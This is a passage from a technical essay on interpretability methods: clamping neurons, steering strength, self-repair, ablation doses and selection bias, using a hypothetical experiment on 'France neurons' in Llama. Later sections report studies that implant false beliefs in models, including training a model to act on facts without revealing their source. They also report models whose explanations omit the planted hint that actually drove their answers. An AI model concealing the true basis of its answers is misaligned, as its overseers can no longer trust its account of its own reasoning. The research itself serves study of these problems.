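Grant and colleagues also measured three common interventions in language models: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and a form of patching that learns which directions to swap. All three moved activations further from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They did not test neuron clamping. They mention that earlier circuit work multiplied features by as much as 15, which makes a limit of 4 look cautious.

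Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless, because the later layers ignore the direction of the change and the output stays the same. They are more worrying when they set off a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. The model might then answer "France", as the researcher predicted, by a route that no real French user would trigger. The change could also alter the model's behaviour on untested prompts. The route may not matter to someone who only wants a chatbot to answer as if the user were in France, but it matters a great deal to someone who claims that these neurons are how the model represents French users.

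Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty when training learned interventions. Picking neurons by hand involves no training, so the practical option is to measure the drift. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Google's Gemma 3 by comparing the residual stream before and after the intervention, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) and the ratio of lengths. It then compares both measures with the variation between ordinary trials.

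The vectors' lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, inside the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Their cosine similarities were above 0.99, but the natural range started at 0.997, so a similarity of 0.992, for example, would fall outside it. The study's better argument against general disruption is that the drift was about the same at every position, but the answer was affected at only one. General disruption would have affected the answer at other positions too.

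The strength can also depend on the prompt. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Distribution Steering* that a fixed strength is either too weak on some inputs or damaging on others, so they adjust it to how far each input already lies within the usual distribution.

### Damage that shows in the answers

Garbled text is the easiest failure to see. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that, as usual, low boosts do little and high boosts make the output incoherent. That study reduced degenerate text with a repetition penalty, which discourages the model from repeating itself. The penalty is reasonable when studying something else, but it can hide the garbling that a researcher needs to see when choosing a strength.

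Many studies track fluency with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Saadatinia and colleagues accepted steered text if its normalised perplexity was between 0.01 and 1.5. The lower limit is very loose. Very low perplexity can also indicate a problem, because text that keeps repeating one phrase is highly predictable.

The forced-answer method detects almost no garbling, because it measures only the model's prediction for the word after "country =". A model that could no longer write a sentence might still give "France" a high probability there.

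Effects can also shrink or reverse as the strength grows, partly because each block rescales the stream before using it. If a push is at right angles to the stream and *p* times as long, rescaling multiplies the size of the original content by 1/√(1 + *p*²). The original content keeps 99.5% of its size at *p* = 0.1, 71% at *p* = 1, and 10% at *p* = 10. That content includes the information that the model is filling in a country, so "France" could become more likely up to some strength and then give way to a word that makes no sense in the box.

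Published strengths cover that whole range. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* cites one steering vector nearly ten times as long as the stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within five points was 1% of the stream's length.

Shifts in unrelated answers are easy to miss unless someone tests for them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite for this, with eleven measures that include fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics and social bias. For each measure, the suite subtracts the steered score from the unsteered one and divides by the measure's range. It then averages the results across measures. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 2 counts as a loss of 0.10, and a fall in knowledge accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65 counts as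 0.05. The average doesn't show how the losses are spread across the measures. An overall score of 0.12 could mean a loss of 0.12 on every measure, or 0.66 on two and none on the rest.

Side effects generally grew with steering strength, but weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that the concepts are entangled in the model. Weakly steering the India neurons might likewise change Llama's prediction of the user's religion, and measuring only the country probability would not detect that change.

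| Problem | How it shows | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Activations outside normal use | Often not visible in the answer | Each neuron's new value as a quantile of its normal range; the stream's change in length and direction, next to natural variation |
| Garbled text | Loops, broken grammar, words that aren't countries after "country =" | Free-form samples at every strength, without a repetition penalty; total probability on all country names |
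| Unrelated shifts | Changes in the guessed gender, job or religion; lower scores on general tests | Other user attributes and a short knowledge and arithmetic test, at every strength |
| Reversal at high strength | The target's probability rises, then falls | The whole curve, including strengths in the opposite direction |

The log should also include an unsteered run through the same code. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes using the run at α = 0 to catch differences between two copies of a model that should be identical. In that paper, α is the size of a vector added to the stream, so α = 0 changes nothing. For a multiplier, the equivalent is α = 1, and a result that differs from the ordinary model's points to a bug.

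### Neurons against vectors and prompts

Someone who wants a model to behave as if the user were French could say so in the prompt. Most recent comparisons of steering with prompting start from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a model must follow an ordinary instruction while working a target concept into its answer. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. In the original study, prompting beat the other methods and autoencoder features did poorly.

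Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had underrated those features, partly because it used one strength for all of them. They tried 20 clamp values for each feature, from 100 to 575, and used cross-validation so that the answers used to choose the strength did not count towards the score. When they chose features using labelled text, steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions.

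In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Their method, FLAS, trains a network to move the activations in several steps that vary from token to token. On concepts outside its training set, it scored 1.015 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 with the 9B model.

Yang and colleagues then tested 23 methods, including FLAS, with their wider set of measures. No activation method on either Gemma model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. The figures below are for the 2B model with English prompts, on the judge's scale of 0 to 2.

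| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned vector, strength varies by token, all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The plain difference vector, which most people would try first, lost nearly as much in fluency as it gained in the concept. Prompting carried over best to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, where it kept all of its improvement in the combined score, while FLAS kept 43%. The closest method to neuron steering was AUSteer, which scales selected units by adaptive amounts. The results by language leave it out because it improved the combined score by less than 0.1.

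Prompting is not always the best method. In Saadatinia and colleagues' tests on reducing toxicity, anger and sycophancy, it produced a usable result in only four of eight cases, and in only one of the four cases on Gemma 2 2B. Getting a small model to stop doing something may be harder than getting it to mention a topic.

None of these benchmarks includes hand-picked neurons or a belief about the user, so they don't show how well the France neurons would compare. They do suggest using a prompt for comparison. The researcher could add "I live in Lyon" to the kimchi description, measure the probability of "France", and find the neuron strength that gives the same probability. If the model's answers about the currency, the licence office and the user's supposed religion then differ between the two methods, changing the neurons has a different effect from adding the sentence.

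## Testing whether the neurons cause the belief

Suppose that clamping the 14 France neurons, at a strength that leaves the rest of Llama's text intact, makes it write "France" in the infobox of a user who loves kimchi jjigae. This suggests that Llama's belief about where the user lives depends on these neurons, but that conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it means for the France neurons | Test |
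|---|---|---|
| Association | They are more active when Llama takes the user to be French | Compare their activations on descriptions with different revealed beliefs |
| Necessity | Without their usual activity, Llama stops answering as if the user were French | Ablate them on descriptions of French users |
| Sufficiency | Forcing them on makes Llama answer as if the user were French | Clamp them on descriptions of other users |
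| Normal use | Llama relies on them in this way when nobody intervenes | Repeat the necessity and sufficiency tests with activations from real descriptions, and check the steps in between |

Clamping the neurons on, as Choi and colleagues did, tests whether they are sufficient to produce an answer. The attribution scores from the circuit search estimate whether they are necessary for it. A neuron can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. If a neuron makes Llama complete any sentence with "France" when clamped to a high activation, it is sufficient for the answer "France", even if no real French user ever activates it. A neuron that makes Llama name some country after "country =" is necessary for the answer "France", but switching it on would not make Llama answer "France" for a Korean user.

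The hardest claim to establish is that the model uses the neurons in its normal operation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and a component's causal relevance from its causal role. They suggest that researchers state the operation a component performs, then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. For example, if the France neurons detect clues about where the user lives, clamping them should change Llama's advice about driving licences, but not its answer when the user asks which country Toronto is in.

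Necessity and sufficiency are both matters of degree. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, measure them by swapping activations between two prompts. Prompt A normally leads to the answer in question and prompt B does not:

necessity = log P(answer on A) − log P(answer on A, with the unit's activation from B)

sufficiency = log P(answer on B, with the unit's activation from A) − log P(answer on B)

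Suppose the swap lowers the probability of "France" from 0.8 to 0.4 for a French user and raises it from 0.01 to 0.10 for a Korean user. Necessity is then ln 2, or about 0.7, and sufficiency is ln 10, or about 2.3. Sufficiency is much higher even though Llama still gives "France" only a 10% chance for the Korean user, so the probabilities are worth reporting as well.

### Activity and effect can pick out different neurons

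Researchers often choose neurons whose activity tracks a belief and assume that the same neurons produce it. Kadir and colleagues ranked neurons by each of these two properties in five models from the Qwen and Gemma families and checked how often the rankings agree. They define a neuron as one coordinate of an attention head's output, so their figures don't carry over directly to MLP neurons.

Each prompt contained a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. The researchers first looked for attention heads whose removal hurt this task more than it hurt control tasks, which left between one and nine heads per model. They then ranked the neurons inside those heads in two ways:

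- **Effect of ablation.** They set the neuron to zero at every token and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.
- **Information gain.** They sorted the neuron's activations at the last token into eight bins, and calculated how much knowing the bin reduced the uncertainty about whether the prompt was a retrieval question or an arithmetic question.

In a simpler case with two bins and equal numbers of retrieval and arithmetic prompts, the uncertainty about the prompt type starts at 1 bit. If a neuron is in the high bin for 90% of the retrieval prompts and 10% of the arithmetic ones, knowing its bin reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the information gain is about 0.53 bits. The calculation doesn't change the model.

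The table shows whether the two rankings put the same neuron first. It also shows how well a classifier that uses only the neuron with the largest ablation effect identifies retrieval prompts, both on held-out prompts from the original source and on a mix of 500 records from a different source and 500 trivia questions.

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUROC, original source | AUROC, new source |
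|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The ablation and information gain rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one model. For Qwen3-8B, they had to agree on the head, because only one had survived the first stage. Part of the disagreement comes from the design, since ablation covers every token and information gain covers only the last. The arithmetic prompts contained no record, so a neuron could score well on information gain by responding to the presence of a record without helping to copy from it. Kadir and colleagues ran the search once per model, so the top neuron might change with a different sample of prompts.

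An AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence in this setting. Randomly picked neurons averaged between 0.63 and 0.75 on the original source, and the chosen neuron in Qwen3-8B did no better. On the new source, three of the five single-neuron classifiers fell below 0.5, while classifiers that used whole heads stayed at 0.971 or above.

A neuron that perfectly separates French from Korean users in one set of synthetic descriptions might fail to do so in real conversations. Ablating or clamping the neuron tests its effect directly, but researchers also need to run that test on varied descriptions.

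### How other components hide a neuron's role

If ablating the France neurons on descriptions of French users barely changes Llama's answers, the neurons may still matter, because other components can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared two quantities:

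- The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit if every other component keeps its original output.
- The total effect is the change when the later layers run on from the altered value.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But later components compensated for the removal, most strongly in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers call this self-repair.

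Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final rescaling step enlarges what remains.

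The best-known example of self-repair is in indirect object identification, the test with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

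Gradient scores largely miss these backups because a dormant backup contributes almost nothing in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. In GPT-2 small, attribution methods separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.67, and ablating one head at a time had an AUROC of 0.60.

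Their own method removes the main components first:

score = effect of ablating the candidate after removing the main components − effect of ablating it in the intact model

This raised the AUROC to 0.94. To check whether any disturbance of similar size would do as well, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real three in depth and in how much removing them changed the output. Starting from those sets gave an AUROC of about 0.40.

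The method needs two forward passes per candidate, which is too many to test every neuron in Llama. Searching only the circuit would take little compute, but the gradient scores that produced the circuit may already have excluded the backup neurons. A version that uses gradients in both conditions did almost as well in GPT-2 small, at 0.938. Someone studying the France neurons could compute attribution scores for the whole network twice, once normally and once with the 14 neurons set to zero, and look for neurons whose scores grow.

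Removing a component can also exaggerate its role. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden change had disrupted other circuits that the song depended on. Setting an always-active neuron to zero may likewise disrupt other circuits in a language model.

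### Treating an ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that an ablation is one arbitrary point on a scale. They use pairs of statements that differ in one detail to study models that judge statements true or false. For each neuron, they define a dose λ, which is +1 at the neuron's normal activation, 0 midway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 at its activation on the other statement.

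Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which takes it past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2, twice the neuron's normal signal. Both changes push the model towards "false", so a researcher who expected the ablation to remove the signal would misread both results.

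Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two MLP neurons in each of four models accounted for more than half of the true-or-false margin. Llama 3 8B had one such neuron, in layer 18. Setting it to its value on the opposite statement cut the margin, summed over both statements of a pair, from 7.78 to 3.67.

They then varied the dose and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the relationship was close to a straight line:

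contribution = baseline + slope × λ

With a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5, a neuron contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2.0 at the opposite value. The neuron opposes the main neuron throughout, and its opposition fades as the signal weakens. Someone who compared only the two ends would mistake this for a backup switching on. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the share with negative slopes may differ elsewhere.

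This account partly conflicts with the idea of dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 small circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule. If compensation is always present, a researcher can measure it from a few moderate doses, but a truly dormant backup appears only after a full removal.

The straight lines also help show where a gradient score, which assumes a linear response, is accurate. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond λ = −1. A score may therefore correctly predict the effect of moving a France neuron between its values for Korean and French users, but be wrong about the effect of clamping it near the top of its range.

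### The word "France" or a French user

The main neurons in this true-or-false task came from a list of neurons that directly promote or suppress words about truth, and the experiment measured success by the logits of such words. These neurons could control which word the model produces without controlling what it takes to be true. The country experiment has the same weakness, because a neuron that raises the probability of the word "France" would pass the infobox test whatever Llama assumes about the user.

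Neurons with a country's name in their description may represent something other than living in that country. The 2026 paper *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* picks features for each country by how much more strongly they activate for that country than for others, weighted by mutual information. The features it finds include Indian cuisine and institutions, Japanese governance, and Russian sanctions and geopolitics. Amplifying the sanctions feature could make a model mention Russia more often without making it treat the user as Russian. Choosing neurons by their activity on French descriptions could likewise produce a set that mostly represents food.

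The most useful questions are the ones where the two explanations predict different answers. The table covers the case where the researcher clamps the France neurons on the description of the Korean user.

| Question from the user | If the neurons only promote the word "France" | If Llama now assumes a French user |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the infobox, "country =" | France | France |
| What is the exchange rate with the US dollar? | Won | Euro |
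| Where can I renew my driving licence? | A Korean office | A French office |
| Which country is Toronto in? | "France" becomes more likely | Canada |
| Which foreign country should I visit for its food? | "France" becomes more likely | "France" becomes less likely |

The last question is especially informative because the two explanations predict changes in opposite directions. The exchange-rate question cannot distinguish a French user from a German or Spanish one, so it needs to be paired with a question about something specific to France.

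Free-form answers also matter because Llama can respond to an open question about driving licences with a question about where the user lives. If clamping the neurons replaces that response with confident directions to a French office, the neurons have affected something that the infobox could not measure. A human or a judge model should read the whole answer, because it may include a hedge in one sentence and advice specific to one country in the next.

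Researchers could test whether the assumption persists by asking about opening hours or public holidays after several unrelated exchanges that don't mention countries. The altered tokens stay in the context, so Llama can draw on them again. But if Llama's first answer named France, its later answers may just be following that answer. A cleaner design removes the first answer from the conversation and asks each question separately.

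The answers should also change together. Suppose that, across many descriptions, the clamp produces a French answer 60% of the time for each of three questions. If the questions depended on unrelated paths, all three answers would be French for about 0.6³, or 22%, of descriptions. If they depended on a shared state, that figure could be close to 60%. It might also be higher than 22% because some descriptions are easier to steer than others. A researcher should therefore compare it with the figure for random neurons clamped equally strongly.

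Several studies use parts of this approach. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) measures what three language models assume about users' demographics, using probes, surprisal (how unexpected a text is to the model), and answers to questions where the user's demographics matter. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a compact representation of the user that researchers can read and change. Altering the user's inferred intent changed whether models refused the same harmful request. This is a strong design because a change in refusals can't come from simply making an attribute's name more likely.

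### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

Researchers who implant false facts in models face a similar problem, since a model may repeat a fact without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test for "belief depth" by checking whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the belief survives challenge, and whether the model represents the fact internally the way it represents true facts.

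One of their false facts is that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model that believes this should use 450 °F when it writes software for a smart oven. It should also give different answers about kitchen safety and about a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. None of these tasks is a direct question about the baking temperature.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B with three methods:

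- **Prompting** presented the fact convincingly in the system prompt. The model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under challenge.
- **AlphaEdit** changes particular weights to replace one fact with another. It did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact and missing the others.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trained the model on tens of thousands of generated documents that assumed the fact was true. This often produced beliefs that passed all three kinds of test, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge.

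Neuron steering could fail in the same way as AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit changes weights permanently and clamping changes activations temporarily, but both act on only a few places in the network, which may affect only some of the answers that depend on a belief. A model can also pass one kind of test and fail another. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

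In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On facts absent from the training data, the success rate on simple questions was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model was less resistant than a model finetuned on the individual fact when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

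They also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model by converting its middle-layer activations into words while it answered and counting words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many more of these words for false facts than for true ones, while the trained model produced about equally few for both. An equivalent test for the France neurons would count words about Korea in the middle layers while Llama gives directions to a French licence office. If those words remained common, Llama might still represent the user as Korean.

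The challenge tests need changing for beliefs about a user. A model should keep stating a fact about gravity when a user disputes it, but the user is the best authority on where they live. If the user says "I live in Seoul" and Llama still recommends French offices, the clamp has probably overridden the model's normal use of evidence. A better test is to ask "What makes you think I live in France?", because an ordinary French user's conversation would contain clues for Llama to cite, while the Korean user's does not.

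Sutradhar and Roger warn against optimising a model for the measure used to judge it. They rewarded their model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its measured belief rate on some tests but made the measure harder to trust. Selecting neurons by their effect on the infobox carries the same risk, so the licence and currency questions should be kept out of the selection.

### Finding a place to edit and finding the mechanism

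Researchers often validate the location of a concept by editing there and checking that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Early work on "knowledge neurons", for example, amplified or suppressed neurons linked to a particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which reports surprising differences between locating facts by causal methods and editing them, lists what a successful edit leaves open:

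- whether edits work better at places with stronger localisation scores
- whether the behaviour can change only through an edit at that place
- whether that place is the best one to edit

All three questions have fairly direct tests. A researcher could clamp each neuron in the circuit alone and plot the size of its effect against its attribution score. If the correlation is weak, the circuit search has contributed little to the choice of neurons. They could also run the same search for effective strengths on 14 neurons from outside the circuit, or add a vector to the residual stream at another layer. If these work equally well, the France neurons are a convenient place to steer from, but the steering result is no special evidence that Llama uses them to represent the user.

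### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions their causal claims depend on, as economists do when they estimate the effect of a policy. They call these identification assumptions, the conditions under which only one causal explanation fits the evidence. They say that high faithfulness or a large steering effect shows that something changed, but that we need further assumptions to conclude that the proposed mechanism is the reason.

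In a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, patching what seemed to be the right direction in a model's activations had the expected effect on its behaviour. Activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, had the same effect, so the success of the patch didn't establish that the model used the first direction.

Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
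2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in the ten papers they examined, or in a further 30. The result for the 30 is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would not appear. Lin and Liu chose the first ten deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them. However, the argument for stating assumptions does not depend on how many papers omit them.

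For the France neurons, the list might look like this:

1. The word after "country =" reflects Llama's belief about the user. Licence answers that stay Korean would count against this.
2. The clamp works through the same route as a real description of a French user. An effect that appears only above the neurons' natural activations would count against this.
3. The effect is specific to these neurons. A similar effect from random neurons at matching strengths would count against this.
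4. The rest of the network does not hide or replace the neurons' contribution. Neurons whose attribution scores grow sharply after an ablation would count against this.

Lin and Liu consider three objections. Some people regard interpretability as engineering, and Lin and Liu say these people can describe their results without causal language. Others think formal requirements are premature, but Lin and Liu reply that interventions rely on the assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down. They accept that the sections could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

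Choi and colleagues reply that a method is good enough for most purposes if it consistently predicts the model's behaviour "across a robust array of counterfactuals". This is reasonable for something like a dashboard that warns users about a chatbot's assumptions. The dashboard needs to be accurate when the chatbot's behaviour changes, but its designers may not care which neurons are responsible.

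Predictions are only as reliable as the range of cases researchers have tested. The single neuron in Qwen3.5-9B classified the original prompts perfectly but did worse than guessing on prompts from a new source. In the user-modelling work, the layer-15 decoder could read Llama's beliefs but mostly failed to steer them. Choi and colleagues say they want features that "causally mediate" the model's responses, so their claim is causal as well as predictive.

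In practice, researchers can both state their assumptions and predict behaviour, because each assumption suggests edits and questions to try. Most of the objections would be met if a set of France neurons correctly changed the licence, currency and holiday answers, left the Toronto answer alone and made Llama less likely to recommend France as a foreign destination. The published neuron experiment checked only the infobox, so it does not yet cover the wide range of counterfactuals required by Choi and colleagues' own standard.

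## Guarding against selection bias

If a researcher chooses a neuron for a causal test because it moved the model's answer on certain prompts, the neuron will usually look more influential on those prompts than it is on others. Some of its measured effect is real influence, and some is a chance fit to those prompts that won't carry over to new ones. The more candidates the researcher looks through, the more of these chance fits will turn up.

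### Double dipping

Neuroscientists met this problem in recordings that cover many places in the brain at once, and they call it circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data to decide what to test and then to run the test. In one of its examples, researchers measure how fast a group of brain cells fires before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then sort the cells by their initial activity, and the quiet cells appear to have become more active. Sorting alone can produce this pattern because each measurement is partly chance, so cells with a low first measurement tend to have a second one closer to average, even if the manipulation did nothing.

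Researchers usually trace the warning about selection bias to Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009). *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of brain activity while people recalled their own past, cites them and mentions two ways to avoid the bias. Researchers can choose brain regions with an independent dataset, or analyse the whole brain without choosing regions, as this team did. Most of the regions that were more active during recall were missing from the networks the team found, so choosing regions by their activity would have given very different networks.

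Researchers rarely intend to select and test on the same data. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until "they lose track of which came first". Someone searching a circuit by hand works in a similar way, clamping a neuron, looking at the answer, keeping or dropping the neuron, and trying another.

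### Fourteen neurons that do nothing

Suppose a circuit search leaves 200 candidate neurons, none of which affects the probability of "France" on average. The researcher clamps each neuron alone on 25 descriptions and averages the change in probability. The change has a standard deviation of 0.10 across descriptions, so a neuron might raise the probability by 0.12 on one and lower it by 0.07 on another. Each average then has a standard error of 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so the 200 averages scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

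The researcher keeps the best 14, which are the top 7%. On a bell curve, the top 7% lie about 1.9 standard errors above the middle on average:

measured effect per neuron = 1.9 × 0.02 = 0.038

effect of the set, if the effects add = 14 × 0.038 ≈ 0.53

Fourteen useless neurons appear to move the probability of "France" by about 0.5. On 25 new descriptions, their combined effect would average zero, give or take 0.075. On the descriptions used to choose the neurons, the best single neuron would show an effect of about 0.055, and a significance test that didn't correct for the other 199 would give it a p-value of about 0.003.

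The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | Average of the best 14 | Set of 14, if effects add | Same set on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates, 25 prompts | 0.038 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Same, but the researcher also picks the direction of each push | 0.044 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 2,000 candidates | 0.056 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 100 prompts | 0.019 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Real effects that vary between neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

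The second row matters for steering because a neuron that lowers the target's probability can also be selected and steered in the opposite direction. Quadrupling the number of prompts only halves the bias. In the last row, the neurons have real effects, but the researcher still overstates them by a factor of two.

The model always gives the same output for the same input, so the 0.53 is not a measurement error. If the effects add, clamping the set moves the average by that much on those 25 descriptions, but it would be a mistake to expect the same shift on other descriptions.

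Real effects rarely add up this neatly, and the example assumes that the probability has room to move both ways. If Llama gives "France" a probability of 0.01 for a Korean user, a clamp cannot lower it by 0.07, so large rises and falls cannot cancel out. If clamping a set of neurons raised "France" from 0.01 to 0.8 on all 25 Korean descriptions, selection would be very hard to accept as the explanation. In the country experiment, the target probably started low on most prompts, which makes selection a less likely explanation for the result. Selection is a bigger worry when the reported shift is modest or the model was unsure to begin with.

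### Labels that neurons match by luck

Choosing neurons because their scores separate labelled prompts has the same problem. In the antonym task, Arora and colleagues asked about six words in each of nine languages, which makes 54 prompts. To find neurons for Arabic, they compared 6 Arabic prompts with the other 48. An unrelated neuron has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and with *n*₁ prompts in one group and *n*₂ in the other, its chance spread is:

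spread = √((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 × *n*₁ × *n*₂)) = √(55 / 3,456) ≈ 0.126

Neurons were kept if their AUROC was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. There are about 25.8 million ways to place the six positive prompts in a ranking of 54, and 12,568 of them pass a cut-off. An unrelated neuron therefore passes by luck about 0.05% of the time, so we would expect about 0.5 false positives among 1,000 independent candidates and 5 among 10,000. The cut-offs are 3.2 standard deviations from 0.5, and a normal approximation gives a higher rate of about 0.15%. It is inaccurate this far out with only six positive prompts, because an AUROC cannot go above 1.

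By chance, about 44 in 10,000 neurons would pass the test for at least one of the nine languages. Arora and colleagues found hundreds of language neurons, more than chance would explain unless they had far more than 10,000 candidates. For the six words, where the test compares 9 prompts with 45 others, about 2 in 10,000 neurons would pass by chance, and they found tens.

These counts assume that no two scores are equal. In practice, a neuron outside a prompt's circuit may have no score there, which creates ties. A neuron that scores on five of the six Arabic prompts and on none of the other 48 gets 11/12, or 0.917, and several neurons in their table have exactly that value. The candidates are also not independent, because neurons in a circuit feed one another. Those that score high by chance therefore tend to come in groups, and one search may find none while another finds thirty. Ten times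 as many prompts would cut the spread to about 0.04 and make a score of 0.9 by chance practically impossible.

### Splitting the prompts three ways

A researcher can divide the prompts into three groups before starting: one for finding the circuit, one for choosing the neurons and how strongly to steer them, and one for testing the result once. In the example with 200 candidates, the effect on the third group would be close to zero, showing that the effect measured on the second group came entirely from selection.

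Using three groups takes more prompts, but not as many as it might seem. For the France neurons, only the first group has to consist of French descriptions, which were scarce in SelfDescribe. The other two groups contain users from elsewhere, and the dataset had hundreds of those. A stricter test would also split by country, choosing the neurons on Korean and Indian descriptions and testing them on Brazilian and Kenyan ones. This would expose neurons that work by cancelling a Korean clue. It would also keep near-copies from ending up in different groups, since two machine-written descriptions of Korean users may well both mention kimchi.

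*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses a three-way split throughout to study whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question with an added sentence claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

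Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the models' residual stream that encodes which option the expert had named, and either erased the stream's component along it or replaced that component with its value for a different option. If the model uses this information to explain itself, the edit should change how the explanation begins. A score of 1 means that the edit moved the model's next-word prediction as far as having the expert name a different option would.

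Of the 2,116 questions, 202 were used to develop the method, 298 to settle the remaining choices and 1,616 to test it. In a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the direction scored 0.0018 on the 298 questions, with a confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test questions, the same edit scored −0.0006, with an interval that included zero. Both scores are tiny, but anyone who had stopped at the 298 questions would have reported an effect.

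### Fixing the rule and the strength beforehand

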